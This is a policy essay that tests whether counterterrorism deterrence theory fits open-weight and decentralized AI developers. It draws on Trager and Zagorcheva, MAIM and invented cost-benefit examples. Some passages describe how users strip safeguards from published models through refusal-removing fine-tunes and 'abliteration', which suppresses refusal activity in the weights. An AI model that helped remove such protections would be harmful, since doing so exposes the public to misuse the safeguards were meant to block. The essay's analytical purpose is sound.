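# Where counterterrorism deterrence theory fails to fit open-source and decentralized AI developers

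## Terrorist networks and open AI developers: who they are and what deterrence means

Deterrence means trying to prevent an act by convincing those who might commit it that they would suffer more, or gain less, than if they refrained. Strategists developed the theory during the Cold War for nuclear-armed states. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, scholars adapted it to terrorist groups, most of which have no capital city or army for an enemy to threaten.

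The companies, universities, volunteers and loose networks that publish artificial intelligence (AI) models for anyone to download are very different from terrorist networks, but these non-state actors now raise a similar question. Users can often remove the models' protections. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some AI safety experts expect a ban "before too long", though he thinks a ban would be a big mistake. A ban works by threatening those who ignore it, and counterterrorism scholars have studied how to threaten non-state actors more closely than most. The comparison is about how threats work and implies no moral likeness, since publishing a model is lawful in most places.

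### Threats and the offers inside them

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) defines deterrence broadly enough to cover non-state actors. Under this definition, a deterrence strategy combines a threat or action that raises the costs an adversary expects from some behavior with a spoken or unspoken offer of something better if the adversary refrains. The deterrer must also be the one who imposes the costs, at least in some circumstances, so talking someone out of an act by argument alone is persuasion rather than deterrence.

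Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to harm something the actor values. A state uses it when it promises to destroy a group's training camps after any attack, or threatens an engineer with prison for publishing a file. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed or not worth the effort, as reinforced cockpit doors do with hijacking. The nearest AI equivalent is a model whose protections are hard to strip out, which would deter people from trying to misuse it even if they feared no penalty. Hedlin wants the United States to lead research on such models.

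Compellence means threatening an actor to make it stop or undo something. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) distinguishes deterrence, which upholds the status quo, from compellence, which tries to change behavior that has already begun. Threatening a developer to keep it from publishing a model is deterrence, while threatening it to make it take down a published model is compellence. Most theorists think compellence is harder because the target has to back down publicly.

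Analysts easily overlook the offer in deterrence, which is the promise to leave an opponent alone if it behaves. Trager and Zagorcheva give an example from the Cold War. A bigger nuclear arsenal strengthens the threat, but it may also tempt its owner to strike first. The owner's promise then becomes harder to believe, and the opponent may decide to strike first itself. A developer could have similar doubts. If it expects to lose its funding and cloud computers whatever it does, it gains nothing by withholding one risky model.

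A threat paired with an offer can deter only if there is a bargaining range, a set of outcomes that both sides prefer to each doing its worst against the other. If two sides want exactly opposite things, no such outcomes exist and deterrence is impossible. Thomas Schelling, the economist who gave the theory much of its vocabulary, wrote that such enemies would "just proceed to hurt and frustrate each other".

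States can also threaten someone other than the person whose conduct they want to change. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, gives the example of the United States telling Iran that it will be held responsible for future actions by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and counting on Iran to restrain the group. Open AI developers seldom have a patron like that, but they do depend on intermediaries such as hosting sites, cloud providers, payment firms and investors. Whether direct or indirect, a threat needs a coercible target, meaning a person, organization or asset that the threat can reach and that can change the outcome by complying. A developer with a known name and address may be reachable but unable to change the outcome, because a file's author cannot get it back after thousands of strangers have copied it.

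### How "undeterrable" terrorists became deterrable

In 2001 and 2002, many officials and scholars held that deterrence would not work against terrorists. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". The political scientist Richard Betts saw only limited use for deterrence in counterterrorism, and Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND, a policy research organization, called the concept too limiting and too naive for the war on terrorism. Trager and Zagorcheva, who collected these views, found three arguments behind them: that terrorists are irrational and so do not weigh costs against benefits, that many are willing to die and so do not fear punishment, and that it is difficult to punish an actor nobody can find, which is known as the return address problem.

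The RAND study that dismissed the word "deterrence" also helped to revive the idea. Sin cites it for the point that violent groups value things a state can put at risk without bombing anyone, such as popularity, religious legitimacy, prestige and safe haven. Trager and Zagorcheva then argued that states can deter many terrorists from some acts. In their view, financiers and suppliers care less about the cause than bombers do, and even the most committed leaders have political goals that a powerful state can advance or block. Their test case was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political aims, then threatened to withdraw that accommodation if the group helped al-Qaida. One case is limited support for a general theory, but in this one the offer mattered as much as the threat. In 2011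 Alex Wilner added deterrence by delegitimization, which means discouraging an act by persuading the actor's own community that it is wrong. (By Trager and Zagorcheva's definition, this is deterrence only if the state causes the loss of standing.) Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel made the case to policymakers in *How to Deter Terrorism* (2012). Sin dates this wave of work from the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s and thinks one of its main gains was to break terrorism into parts, from recruitment and financing to the attack itself, so that a state could match each part with a threat that might work on it.

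### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

A modern AI model's behavior depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. An open developer is any person or organization that trains, modifies or publishes open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open source" traditionally means releasing more than the weights, including the code and the data. Few releases go that far, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

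Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records, while somebody else might use the same technique to remove its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Özcan and colleagues stress that removing safeguards this way costs little, and that people can also weaken them by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless. They also doubt that licences help much, pointing to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. A company can correct or withdraw a model if it keeps the weights private, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

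Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. To produce one token, a word or a piece of one, a computer performs about two operations for each weight in use. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and it must do this for every token of the training data. The current model from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, has 535 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for any one token. At six operations per weight, training it on the planned 18.75 trillion tokens takes about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), put the figure at 2.7 × 10²⁴, spread over about three months on eleven of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. Answering a question in a thousand tokens takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, more than fifty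 billion times fewer.

Users are limited by memory, because the processor needs quick access to the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), they fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is too much for a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Businesses can rent large enough servers, while individuals usually use smaller models. Those improve fast. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that it takes a year or less for a model that fits on a consumer graphics card to match the best systems.

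### Five kinds of open developer

Companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and most of those companies are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of December 3, 2026, with a score of 337 on an index of general ability. The best closed model had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1, led the American open-weight models with 323 and was 177 days behind. One company's decision can change how capable the best open-weight model is. In late October, when Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro but not yet released its weights, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points on a separate index. The best models that anyone could download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, had 32. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, raising the best available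 score by 14 points.

Moonshot has commercial reasons for publishing its model weights. Its previous model, Kimi K3, drew so many customers in July 2026 that the company stopped taking new subscriptions after three days because it didn't have enough computers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights let other firms run the model on their own machines, which helped Moonshot compete with American companies that keep their weights private.

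Universities and nonprofit laboratories publish more and build smaller models. Marin posts its code, data recipes, training curves and failed experiments online as it works. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive donated the compute for the current run, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement by Marin's partner organization, Open Athena. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five small models, along with 1,707 snapshots saved during training, so that researchers can study how such models learn. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-chip machine, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026).

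Some open developers are single people or very small groups who work under their own names. Since 2023, the engineer Eric Hartford has published the Dolphin models, which are companies' open-weight models that he fine-tuned on data he had filtered to remove refusals. Other small groups have different aims. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

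Other developers give only a screen name. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, whoever runs the account huihui-ai has uploaded many "abliterated" copies of well-known models. Abliteration means finding the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests and editing the weights to suppress it. This takes only a copy of the weights and a fairly ordinary machine, so an uploader doesn't need a training cluster or an employer. The hosting site may hold an email address or payment record that the public can't see.

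Decentralized training means training one model over the internet on computers owned by many independent participants. *Agora* (2026) describes training Pluralis-8B on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, which joined and left over 40 days. No participant ever held the full weights. A larger run produced the 72-billion-weight model of *Covenant-72B* (2026) and rewarded contributors for their computing power. Both projects have organizers who wrote the software and published the results. Both models are much smaller than the leading ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 39 times as many weights as the Covenant model, and although size is only a rough guide, a gap that wide suggests a real difference in ability.

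The table compares a terrorist network with these five kinds of developer. Its entries are first approximations, and evidence from surveys, courts and laboratories may show that some are wrong.

| Actor | Legality | Identifiability | What they value | Public support | What remains after they act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist network | Illegal | Leaders often known by name but hard to locate | Political or religious goals, standing among supporters, safe haven | Usually a minority | Deaths, damage, fear, publicity |
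| Company publishing weights | Legal in most countries | Registered, with offices and staff | Revenue, users, investors | Wide among customers and programmers, disputed among safety experts | Weights that anyone can copy |
| University or nonprofit laboratory | Legal | Named staff and funders | Scientific credit, grants, public access | Wide | Weights, often with data, code and training records |
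| Named volunteer or small collective | Mostly legal | Public name | Reputation, independence, service to a community | Strong in its own circle | Weights, usually modified from a company's model |
| Anonymous uploader | Often legal, sometimes in breach of a licence or site rule | Screen name, though a host may know more | Largely unknown | A niche following | Modified weights, often without safeguards |
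| Decentralized training network | Mostly legal, with few rules written for it | Organizers known, many contributors not | Independence from large firms, payment for computing power | Little known outside the field | Weights, and software for repeating the run |

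## The conditions for deterring a non-state group, applied to AI developers

Trager and Zagorcheva argue in two steps that states can deter terrorists. They first answer the objections that officials and scholars raised after 2001, then set out the conditions a threat has to meet. They had in mind groups that plan violence in secret, so both steps need checking against AI developers who publish files under their own names and often announce the release.

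### The objections of 2001

Deterrence works only on opponents who consider consequences, and critics doubted that terrorists do. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics to serve them, whatever an individual bomber's state of mind. Before the 2003 Iraq war, for example, al-Qaida decided to work with Iraq's Baathists, whose beliefs it opposed. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued decades earlier that deterrence requires "much less than full rationality". Open developers have budgets and deadlines, and the larger ones have lawyers, so the critics' objection is weak in their case.

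Trager and Zagorcheva take the problem of extreme motivation more seriously. They define motivation as how far someone values political goals above other things, such as life, liberty, property and social standing, but they count social standing only if it does not come from the terrorism itself. A businessman who secretly funds a bombing campaign can lose the respect of his customers, but a militant admired for his bombings won't lose his admirers' respect by planning another. This distinction matters a good deal for open-source AI, where reputation comes from both kinds of source. An engineer who made his name by publishing models gains standing with every release, so a state can't use that part of his reputation against him. It can threaten only the standing he gets elsewhere, such as from an employer or a university.

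Trager and Zagorcheva give three replies to the return address problem. First, states find terrorists when they spend enough on the search, and many groups operate from known bases, as Abu Sayyaf did on the Philippine islands of Basilan and Jolo. Second, states can damage a group's cause without finding anyone, for example by sending aid to the government it is fighting. Third, they claim that difficulty finding people matters only when those people are highly motivated. Most open developers list an address on their website, so the problem arises only for anonymous uploaders and the scattered contributors to a training network. The claim about motivation is wrong for the uploaders, as a short calculation will show.

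### What a threat has to satisfy

Any kind of deterrence requires the target to understand the threat and let costs and benefits influence its decision. Deterrence by punishment also requires the state to be able to harm something the target values more than what it expects to gain by acting. The target must believe both that the state will carry out the threat if it acts and that the state will leave it alone if it complies. It will believe the threat only if the state can carry it out and would be better off in the long run doing so than letting the matter drop. There must also be a bargaining range, meaning some outcome that both sides prefer to conflict.

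Trager and Zagorcheva then sort terrorist groups by how motivated they are and by whether a state could grant some of what they want. Ordinary threats of punishment, against money, freedom or life, can deter modestly motivated people. Against a highly motivated group with some negotiable goals, they advise threatening the cause itself. They give up on deterrence only where a highly motivated group wants exactly the opposite of what the state wants. They think only parts of the al-Qaida network fit this description from the American point of view, and they warn that such a group may go quiet after a threat because it is preparing something larger. Denial can help against all of these groups, since hardening a target makes attacking it less rewarding.

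Their main case, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, shows how a state can threaten a group's cause. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments warned the group that the United States might add it to its list of foreign terrorist organizations, which would restrict its fundraising abroad. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and of Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian militant network. A year later American officials warned that the group's region would lose $30 million in aid if the group kept its links to Jemaah Islamiah. Both threats relied on the group caring far more about the southern Philippines than about a worldwide holy war.

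Open developers have similar local concerns. A start-up wants customers, a university laboratory wants to publish research, and the Māori broadcaster in New Zealand wants speech models for its own language. None of them needs to release the most dangerous model it could build. A state could therefore protect ordinary open releases and withdraw the protection from anyone who crosses a stated line. Trager and Zagorcheva add that a concession gives leverage only if the state can take it back. Freeing prisoners doesn't give leverage, because a state can't easily recapture them. A state could instead offer developers yearly grants of computing time, which it can decline to renew.

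### Condition by condition

The table shows how each condition applies to the five kinds of developer. "Transfers" means that a state can meet the condition in roughly the way Trager and Zagorcheva describe. "Inverts" means that something hard with terrorists is easy with developers, or the reverse. "Fails" means that a state has no obvious way to meet the condition.

| Condition | Company | University or nonprofit laboratory | Named volunteer | Anonymous uploader | Decentralized network |
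|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target understands the threat | Transfers, if the line is clear before release | Transfers, on the same terms | Transfers, with less legal help | Doubtful, since the state can only announce it publicly | Transfers for organizers, doubtful for contributors |
| Costs and benefits influence the decision | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers, unless release is a matter of principle | Transfers, but the expected costs are tiny | Transfers, especially for contributors who want payment |
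| State can harm something the target values | Inverts: revenue and offices are in plain view | Inverts: grants and jobs are in plain view | Inverts for a job, fails for standing earned by releasing | Fails unless a host gives up the name | Inverts for organizers, fails for most contributors |
| Target believes the threat | Inverts: easy to carry out, hard to justify | Inverts, for the same reason | Inverts, for the same reason | Fails | Inverts for organizers, fails for most contributors |
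| Target believes the offer | Transfers, if ordinary releases stay safe | Transfers, on the same terms | Transfers, on the same terms | Fails: the state already leaves the uploader alone | Transfers for organizers |
| Preferences overlap | Inverts: the overlap is wide | Inverts: the overlap is wide | Inverts for most, fails for anyone who rejects all limits | Unknown | Narrow if the aim is a run that nobody can stop |

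States have failed to meet even the seemingly simple condition that the other side understand a threat. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, describes how Israel and Hezbollah had reached a rough understanding by the late 1990s about which attacks would bring heavy retaliation. In 2006 Hezbollah kidnapped Israeli soldiers at the border, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he had not seen even a one percent chance of a war on that scale and would not have ordered the kidnapping if he had. Wilner argues that Israel had changed its red lines without making this clear. Nasrallah had reasons to play down his own responsibility, so his account is weak evidence of what he expected, but it is consistent with the theory that a threat cannot deter a group that has not heard it.

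With AI, even a developer who reads every rule may not know where the red line is. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a checklist of seven conditions in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper concerns the United States and China, not private developers, but it is useful here because three of the conditions are about the red line: nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and the state can communicate it clearly.

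MIRI finds all three conditions hard to meet for AI. Models improve broadly, so one built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly how good the next model will be even at a single task, and a model's abilities keep growing after training as people add tools and techniques. Publishing the weights makes this last problem worse, because strangers can then add the tools. An honest laboratory couldn't be sure whether it was complying with a rule against releasing any model that could help with a serious cyberattack. A limit on training compute would be much clearer, but it would ban some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

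Terrorists and open AI developers have different reasons to doubt a state's threats. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, argues that the United States could in theory deter parts of a terrorist network but never will, because Americans would not accept some of the threats that would work, and terrorists know it. Those threats, in his view, include overthrowing governments, nuclear retaliation and killing terrorists' relatives. He overstates the case, because the Moro Islamic Liberation Front cooperated under threats involving aid money and a terrorist listing. Still, his point that domestic opposition makes a threat less believable also applies to open developers. A named developer would take a modest fine or a lost contract seriously, and a state could easily impose either. But the state would be punishing a lawful act that many of its own citizens approve of,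 and a laboratory may doubt the threat because a court or a legislature could block it.

Most of the companies behind the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American threat against them has to work through foreign customers, suppliers and investors. The Chinese government is much better placed to threaten them, if it wants to.

A threat also fails to coerce if the target cannot avoid the punishment by complying, a principle that Goldman (2015) takes from Thomas Schelling in *Navigating Deterrence*. In Goldman's example, President Barack Obama warned Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, in March 2011 that he would face military action unless he complied with a United Nations resolution to protect civilians. But Obama had said two weeks earlier that Qaddafi had to leave power. Qaddafi could reasonably conclude that obeying would not save him, so he had no reason to obey.

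An AI company would have little reason to think that holding back one model would satisfy officials who were also campaigning to end open release altogether. Qaddafi faced the same problem with far higher stakes. Wilner sees this flaw in the campaign against al-Qaida, whose leaders had no reason to think that stopping their attacks would stop the hunt for them. A promise to be left alone fails for a different reason with an anonymous uploader, who gains nothing from it if nobody is pursuing them.

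### The decision rule, with invented numbers

Trager and Zagorcheva describe an attack as a series of stages and give a rule for each of them. The terrorist or supporter holds back when the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its probability. In symbols, a person holds back when

p × C > q × B

where p is the chance of punishment, C is what the punishment would cost that person, q is the chance that the act succeeds, and B is the benefit if it does. For someone publishing a model, success means that the weights go online and people use them.

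The numbers below are invented. They are in arbitrary units and serve only to show how the rule behaves.

| Invented actor | Expected cost (p × C) | Expected benefit (q × B) | Decision | Chance of punishment at which the two sides balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed attacker | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.3 × 1000 = 300 | Goes ahead | None: it would have to be 300% |
| Named researcher | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | Holds back | 18% |
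| Anonymous uploader | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | Goes ahead | 4.75% |

The attacker is the kind of person the sceptics of 2001 worried about. Even certain punishment would not stop him, because he values his cause too much. The researcher would give up even if the state punished only one release in five.

The uploader values his release a quarter as much as the researcher values hers, but he still goes ahead. Trager and Zagorcheva hold that weakly motivated people are easy to deter even when they are hard to find, just as police deter half-hearted criminals without catching every criminal. Their comparison works where a crime takes effort and carries a fair chance of arrest. Uploading a file takes little effort, almost always succeeds, and in this example leads to punishment one time in fifty, so the expected punishment is too small to deter even a weakly motivated uploader.

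A small change in the chance of punishment would also reverse this result. If a hosting site's records raised that chance from 2% to 5%, the expected cost would be 5, slightly more than the benefit, and the uploader would hold back. So the claim about weakly motivated people may still hold wherever somebody can match accounts to names. Raising the penalty is a poor substitute. At a 2% chance of punishment, the state would have to threaten a penalty of nearly 240, more than twice what the researcher faces, to deter an act the uploader hardly cares about.

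The rule leaves out the loss a company may suffer by doing nothing. Wilner cites Gary Schaub's point that some people see inaction as a loss in itself. Suppose a company expects a benefit of 0.9 × 60 = 54 from publishing its weights and a punishment of 0.95 × 100 = 95. By the rule, it should hold back. But if holding back would also lose it customers worth 50 to a rival, the benefit of publishing rises to 54 + 50 = 104, which exceeds 95, and the company publishes. A state could change this by threatening the rival as well, because then neither company would lose customers to the other by waiting. That is hard to arrange when the companies are in different countries, for example one in Hangzhou and the other in Seattle.

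Attitudes to risk also differ. Wilner cites the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein's argument that equally rational people may try either to limit their losses or to maximize their gains. Two researchers facing the same odds could therefore decide differently, and a state that set its penalties for the average attitude to risk would misjudge both.

### Early stages and replaceable people

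Trager and Zagorcheva's most practical advice is to threaten people early. Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers of September 11, began planning and recruiting in Hamburg as early as 1996. Over the next five years the plotters had to arrange money, visas, accommodation and flying lessons. At each of those stages the chance of eventual success was lower than on the morning of the attack, so a smaller threat could have had the same effect. The invented attacker goes ahead when his chance of success is 30%. If only 4% of plans at an early stage lead to a successful attack, his expected benefit at that stage is 0.04 × 1000 = 40, and the same punishment, worth 50, is enough to stop him. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that some people who would die for a certain success won't start on a plan that may fail.

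Model developers face less uncertainty that a state could exploit to deter them. A laboratory that has paid for a large training run has good reason to expect a usable model. Someone who removes the refusals from a published model may need only an afternoon, which leaves the state no early stage to threaten. A company's project takes months and a great deal of hardware, so others can detect it early. But training looks the same whether the company intends to publish the weights or keep them, and the company can wait until the last week to decide. A threat against training would therefore affect closed developers as well as open ones.

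MIRI suggests drawing red lines as early as the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of computing power in data centers, where monitoring is practical, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. Such red lines could cover Moonshot or Marin, but they would miss the volunteers and uploaders who start from weights that someone else has already published.

A threat can also come after a company announces a release but before it happens, as in the gap before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. But customers and journalists are already waiting by then, so the threat has most of the drawbacks of compellence.

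Trager and Zagorcheva note in a footnote that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when few others would take their place, which is often true only to a limited degree in modern terrorist networks. Open developers differ widely in how easily they can be replaced. Very few organizations can train a model near the top of the open-weight rankings, so a threat that stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro would have left the best available open-weight model clearly less capable until another company caught up. Volunteers who fine-tune other people's models are much easier to replace, and anonymous uploaders are easier still. Deterring one of them achieves almost nothing if another uploads an equivalent file, because one upload is enough for everyone.

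Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that when there are only a few serious groups, a state that can't fight two at once can threaten to concentrate on whichever proves more dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be slightly less violent than the other, and neither can trust the other to coordinate. A similar threat might work on the few companies at the top of the open-weight rankings. The state could announce that it would scrutinize only the most capable open release, which would give each company a reason to stay behind the leader. But companies compete for first place because it attracts customers, and a model slightly behind the leader may be nearly as useful to a criminal. The threat might slow the leaders a little without much changing what people can download.

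A state that threatens every group at once can push them to work together. Trager and Zagorcheva describe how the communist New People's Army in the Philippines announced that it would join forces with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front after Western governments labeled the New People's Army terrorist and froze its assets. Similarly, a government that treated a careful university laboratory like someone who uploads models without safeguards would give the laboratory a reason to side with the uploader.

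### Wilner on legitimacy

Through delegitimization, Wilner seeks to threaten things that bombing can't reach. Terrorist leaders depend on a wider community for recruits, money and shelter, and the community can withdraw them. Wilner hopes to persuade the people who neither fully support al-Qaida nor fully reject it.

Wilner gives several examples of terrorists restraining themselves. A Hamas leader told followers that using poison was against Islamic teaching. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who ran al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, killed so many Muslims that Ayman al-Zawahiri, the organization's second in command, rebuked him. After the branch bombed hotels in Amman in 2005, killing more than 60 people, most of them Muslim Jordanians, Zarqawi felt obliged to justify the attack in public. Wilner sees this as a sign that a norm was taking hold.

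These episodes show that terrorists care about their standing, but they are much weaker evidence that a state can deter terrorists by threatening it, because the restraint mostly came from inside the movement. One of Wilner's examples concerns spectacle rather than legitimacy. Zawahiri reportedly called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003 because it would have looked feeble after September 11. The best example of a state deliberately attacking a terrorist's standing is Saudi Arabia's treatment of Osama bin Laden. In 1994 it revoked his citizenship, froze his assets and got his brother to denounce him on the family's behalf, but he still attacked the United States seven years later.

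The method is harder to apply to open developers. The people in the middle whom Wilner wants to win over already think that killing civilians is wrong, so the state is asking them to act on that belief. But programmers and researchers mostly think that publishing is good, so a government that attacks publishing as such is asking them to change their minds. A narrower appeal has better prospects, because somebody who defends open release in general may well be disgusted by a model tuned to help poison a water supply, and may say so to the person who made it.

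Who delivers the message matters too. Wilner thinks the effort against al-Qaida needs Muslim scholars and community leaders. The equivalent here would be respected developers, since officials have little standing in the community. Company staff and university researchers have colleagues whose opinions carry weight outside the world of open models, but an uploader who attracts followers by stripping out safeguards would probably attract more if he were denounced.

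### Developers as suppliers

So far, the theory has been applied as if the developer were the terrorist, which is wrong for most developers. A laboratory may publish a model that a stranger uses months later to commit fraud or plan an attack. The laboratory did not intend the crime and may never hear of it. Its closest counterparts in a terrorist network are the people who provide money, materials or shelter. Goldman notes that such people may be easier to deter than bombers because many financiers have lawful businesses and care about their reputations. AI companies fit this description fairly well.

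Wilner's most developed account of suppliers concerns weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist group would probably need a state's help to get one, and investigators could trace the weapon to its source. When North Korea tested a nuclear device, President Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear material to other states or to terrorists. Wilner adds that after an anonymous attack, suspicion may fall on any state that had talked as if it might supply such a weapon, so a state that sponsors terrorism has a reason to tone down its language even if it never supplies one.

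A threat to hold a supplier responsible for what recipients do relies on the supplier choosing whom to supply. North Korea would know which group it was arming and could refuse. Few states have nuclear weapons, so the list of suspects is short. A developer who publishes weights supplies everybody at once, usually without knowing who they are, and can't refuse one person without refusing all of them. Most recipients will do nothing wrong. A developer facing such a threat can respond only by not publishing or by building safeguards that are harder to remove.

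The invented researcher held back because punishment for publishing was nearly certain. Under a supplier's threat, she is punished only if somebody commits a serious crime with the model and investigators trace the crime to it. Suppose the chance of such a crime is 5% and the chance of tracing it is 50%. Her expected penalty is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, well below her expected benefit of 18, so she publishes. The state could deter her again by making the penalty more than seven times as large. But it would then be threatening her with ruin over a stranger's crime, and the larger the penalty, the less likely she is to believe that a court would impose it.

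Trager and Zagorcheva's theory fits the person who misuses a model much better than it fits the model's developer. The misuser intends the harm, and the act is a crime almost everywhere. A plan to release a pathogen has stages, from finding instructions to obtaining materials, and a state can threaten punishment at any of them. It can also use denial at the stages that require something physical, for example by having companies that make DNA to order refuse requests for known pathogens. Downloading the model can't usefully serve as a trigger for punishment, because thousands of people download the same file for ordinary reasons.

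Deterrence theory applies directly when the developer is also the misuser, because producing the weapon is then an early stage of the attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people by releasing sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, made the nerve gas itself. That took a long time and gave the police something to find. A fraud gang that fine-tuned an open-weight model to write convincing fake bank messages, then used it on its own victims, would also be both developer and misuser. Its intentions would be as criminal as Aum's, so the state could threaten to punish its preparations without alarming honest developers. But those preparations would look like what thousands of hobbyists do every weekend, and they would be short, leaving the police much less time than they had with Aum.

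Combining the roles also leaves the original supplier in place. A small gang can't afford to train a strong model from scratch, so it starts from weights that another developer published, and the gang's use of them doesn't make that developer a criminal. A government laboratory could train its own model and then misuse it, but that would be a case of one state deterring another, which the older theory already covers.

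### The claim that non-state actors are beyond robust deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed MAIM. Hendrycks announced the paper in a forum post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain). He wrote that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways, but "nonstate actors cannot be ...". He therefore recommends keeping dangerous capabilities away from them. States would track advanced chips, developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use.

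The sentence comes in a passage about denying computing power to terrorists and rogue states, and the post's only argument for it is the contrast with powerful nations. Taken literally, it covers Moonshot, Ai2 and every volunteer with a Hugging Face account, and it is wrong for most of them. A registered company is in some ways easier to deter than a nuclear power, because its assets are in plain view and it cannot retaliate with missiles.

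As a claim about terrorists, the sentence is the one Trager and Zagorcheva set out to refute in 2006, but their argument answers only part of it. They show that a state can deter some groups from some acts, and they work out one case in detail. They also accept that parts of al-Qaida are beyond deterrence and that a quiet spell may precede a bigger attack. Such partial deterrence is worth having against a series of bombings, since each one prevented saves lives. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about a single group using AI to engineer a pathogen, and deterring nine groups out of ten is not enough to prevent that. The disagreement is mostly about the word "robust", and the 2006 article does little to show that deterrence is robust enough for this purpose.

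The two sides are closer on policy than they look. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend denial against every kind of group, and controls on chips and weights may work as denial if they persuade a group that trying is pointless. But Wilner, following the strategist Glenn Snyder, separates denial, which changes an opponent's mind, from defense, which only limits the damage if deterrence fails. The overlap is therefore incomplete, because chip controls would be useful as defense even against a group that never changed its mind.

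The post does not discuss how open developers affect this scheme. Protecting weights from theft is one of its three measures, and a company that publishes a model's weights gives up that measure for that model. The recommendation concerns the most advanced systems, which their owners mostly keep private. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a dangerous capability that first appears in a protected model may soon be available for anyone to download. The strategy therefore mainly needs to influence a lawful company's decision to publish, which is easier to deter than a terrorist's decision to attack.

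The contrast with powerful nations is also weaker than Hendrycks's sentence implies. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay a determined state, because developers can resume from a saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises its essay describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects without stopping either side's progress, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) defends MAIM against its critics, still on the basis that capable nations would threaten each other's projects before a rival's lead became permanent. A state could threaten an open developer's training run in the same way, but only until the developer publishes the weights.

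## Surveys and platform data on what open developers value

The size of the threat needed to stop a developer from publishing depends on what she hopes to gain and what she has to lose. Researchers have not yet quantified either for AI models. But they have been asking programmers since about 2000 why they give their work away, and Hugging Face has recorded each model's downloads since 2020.

### Why programmers give software away

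Open-source software is decades older than open-weight AI, so most of the research concerns open-source programmers. Economists found their behavior puzzling. *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) explained much of it by "career concerns", meaning that people work hard now to show future employers what they can do and get a better job later. Any employer can inspect a programmer's fix for a difficult bug in a public project, while good work inside a company is mostly invisible to outsiders.

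If open developers published mainly to impress employers, they would be fairly easy to deter, because they would have to use names that employers can trace and would have careers to lose.

Wage data partly support the theory. Economists who followed contributors to three Apache software projects between 1998 and 2002 found that contributing more did not raise a programmer's pay, but that reaching a higher rank in the Apache community was associated with wages 13% to 27% higher. A criminal conviction could cost a programmer their whole salary, so a state could threaten a loss much larger than that wage gain.

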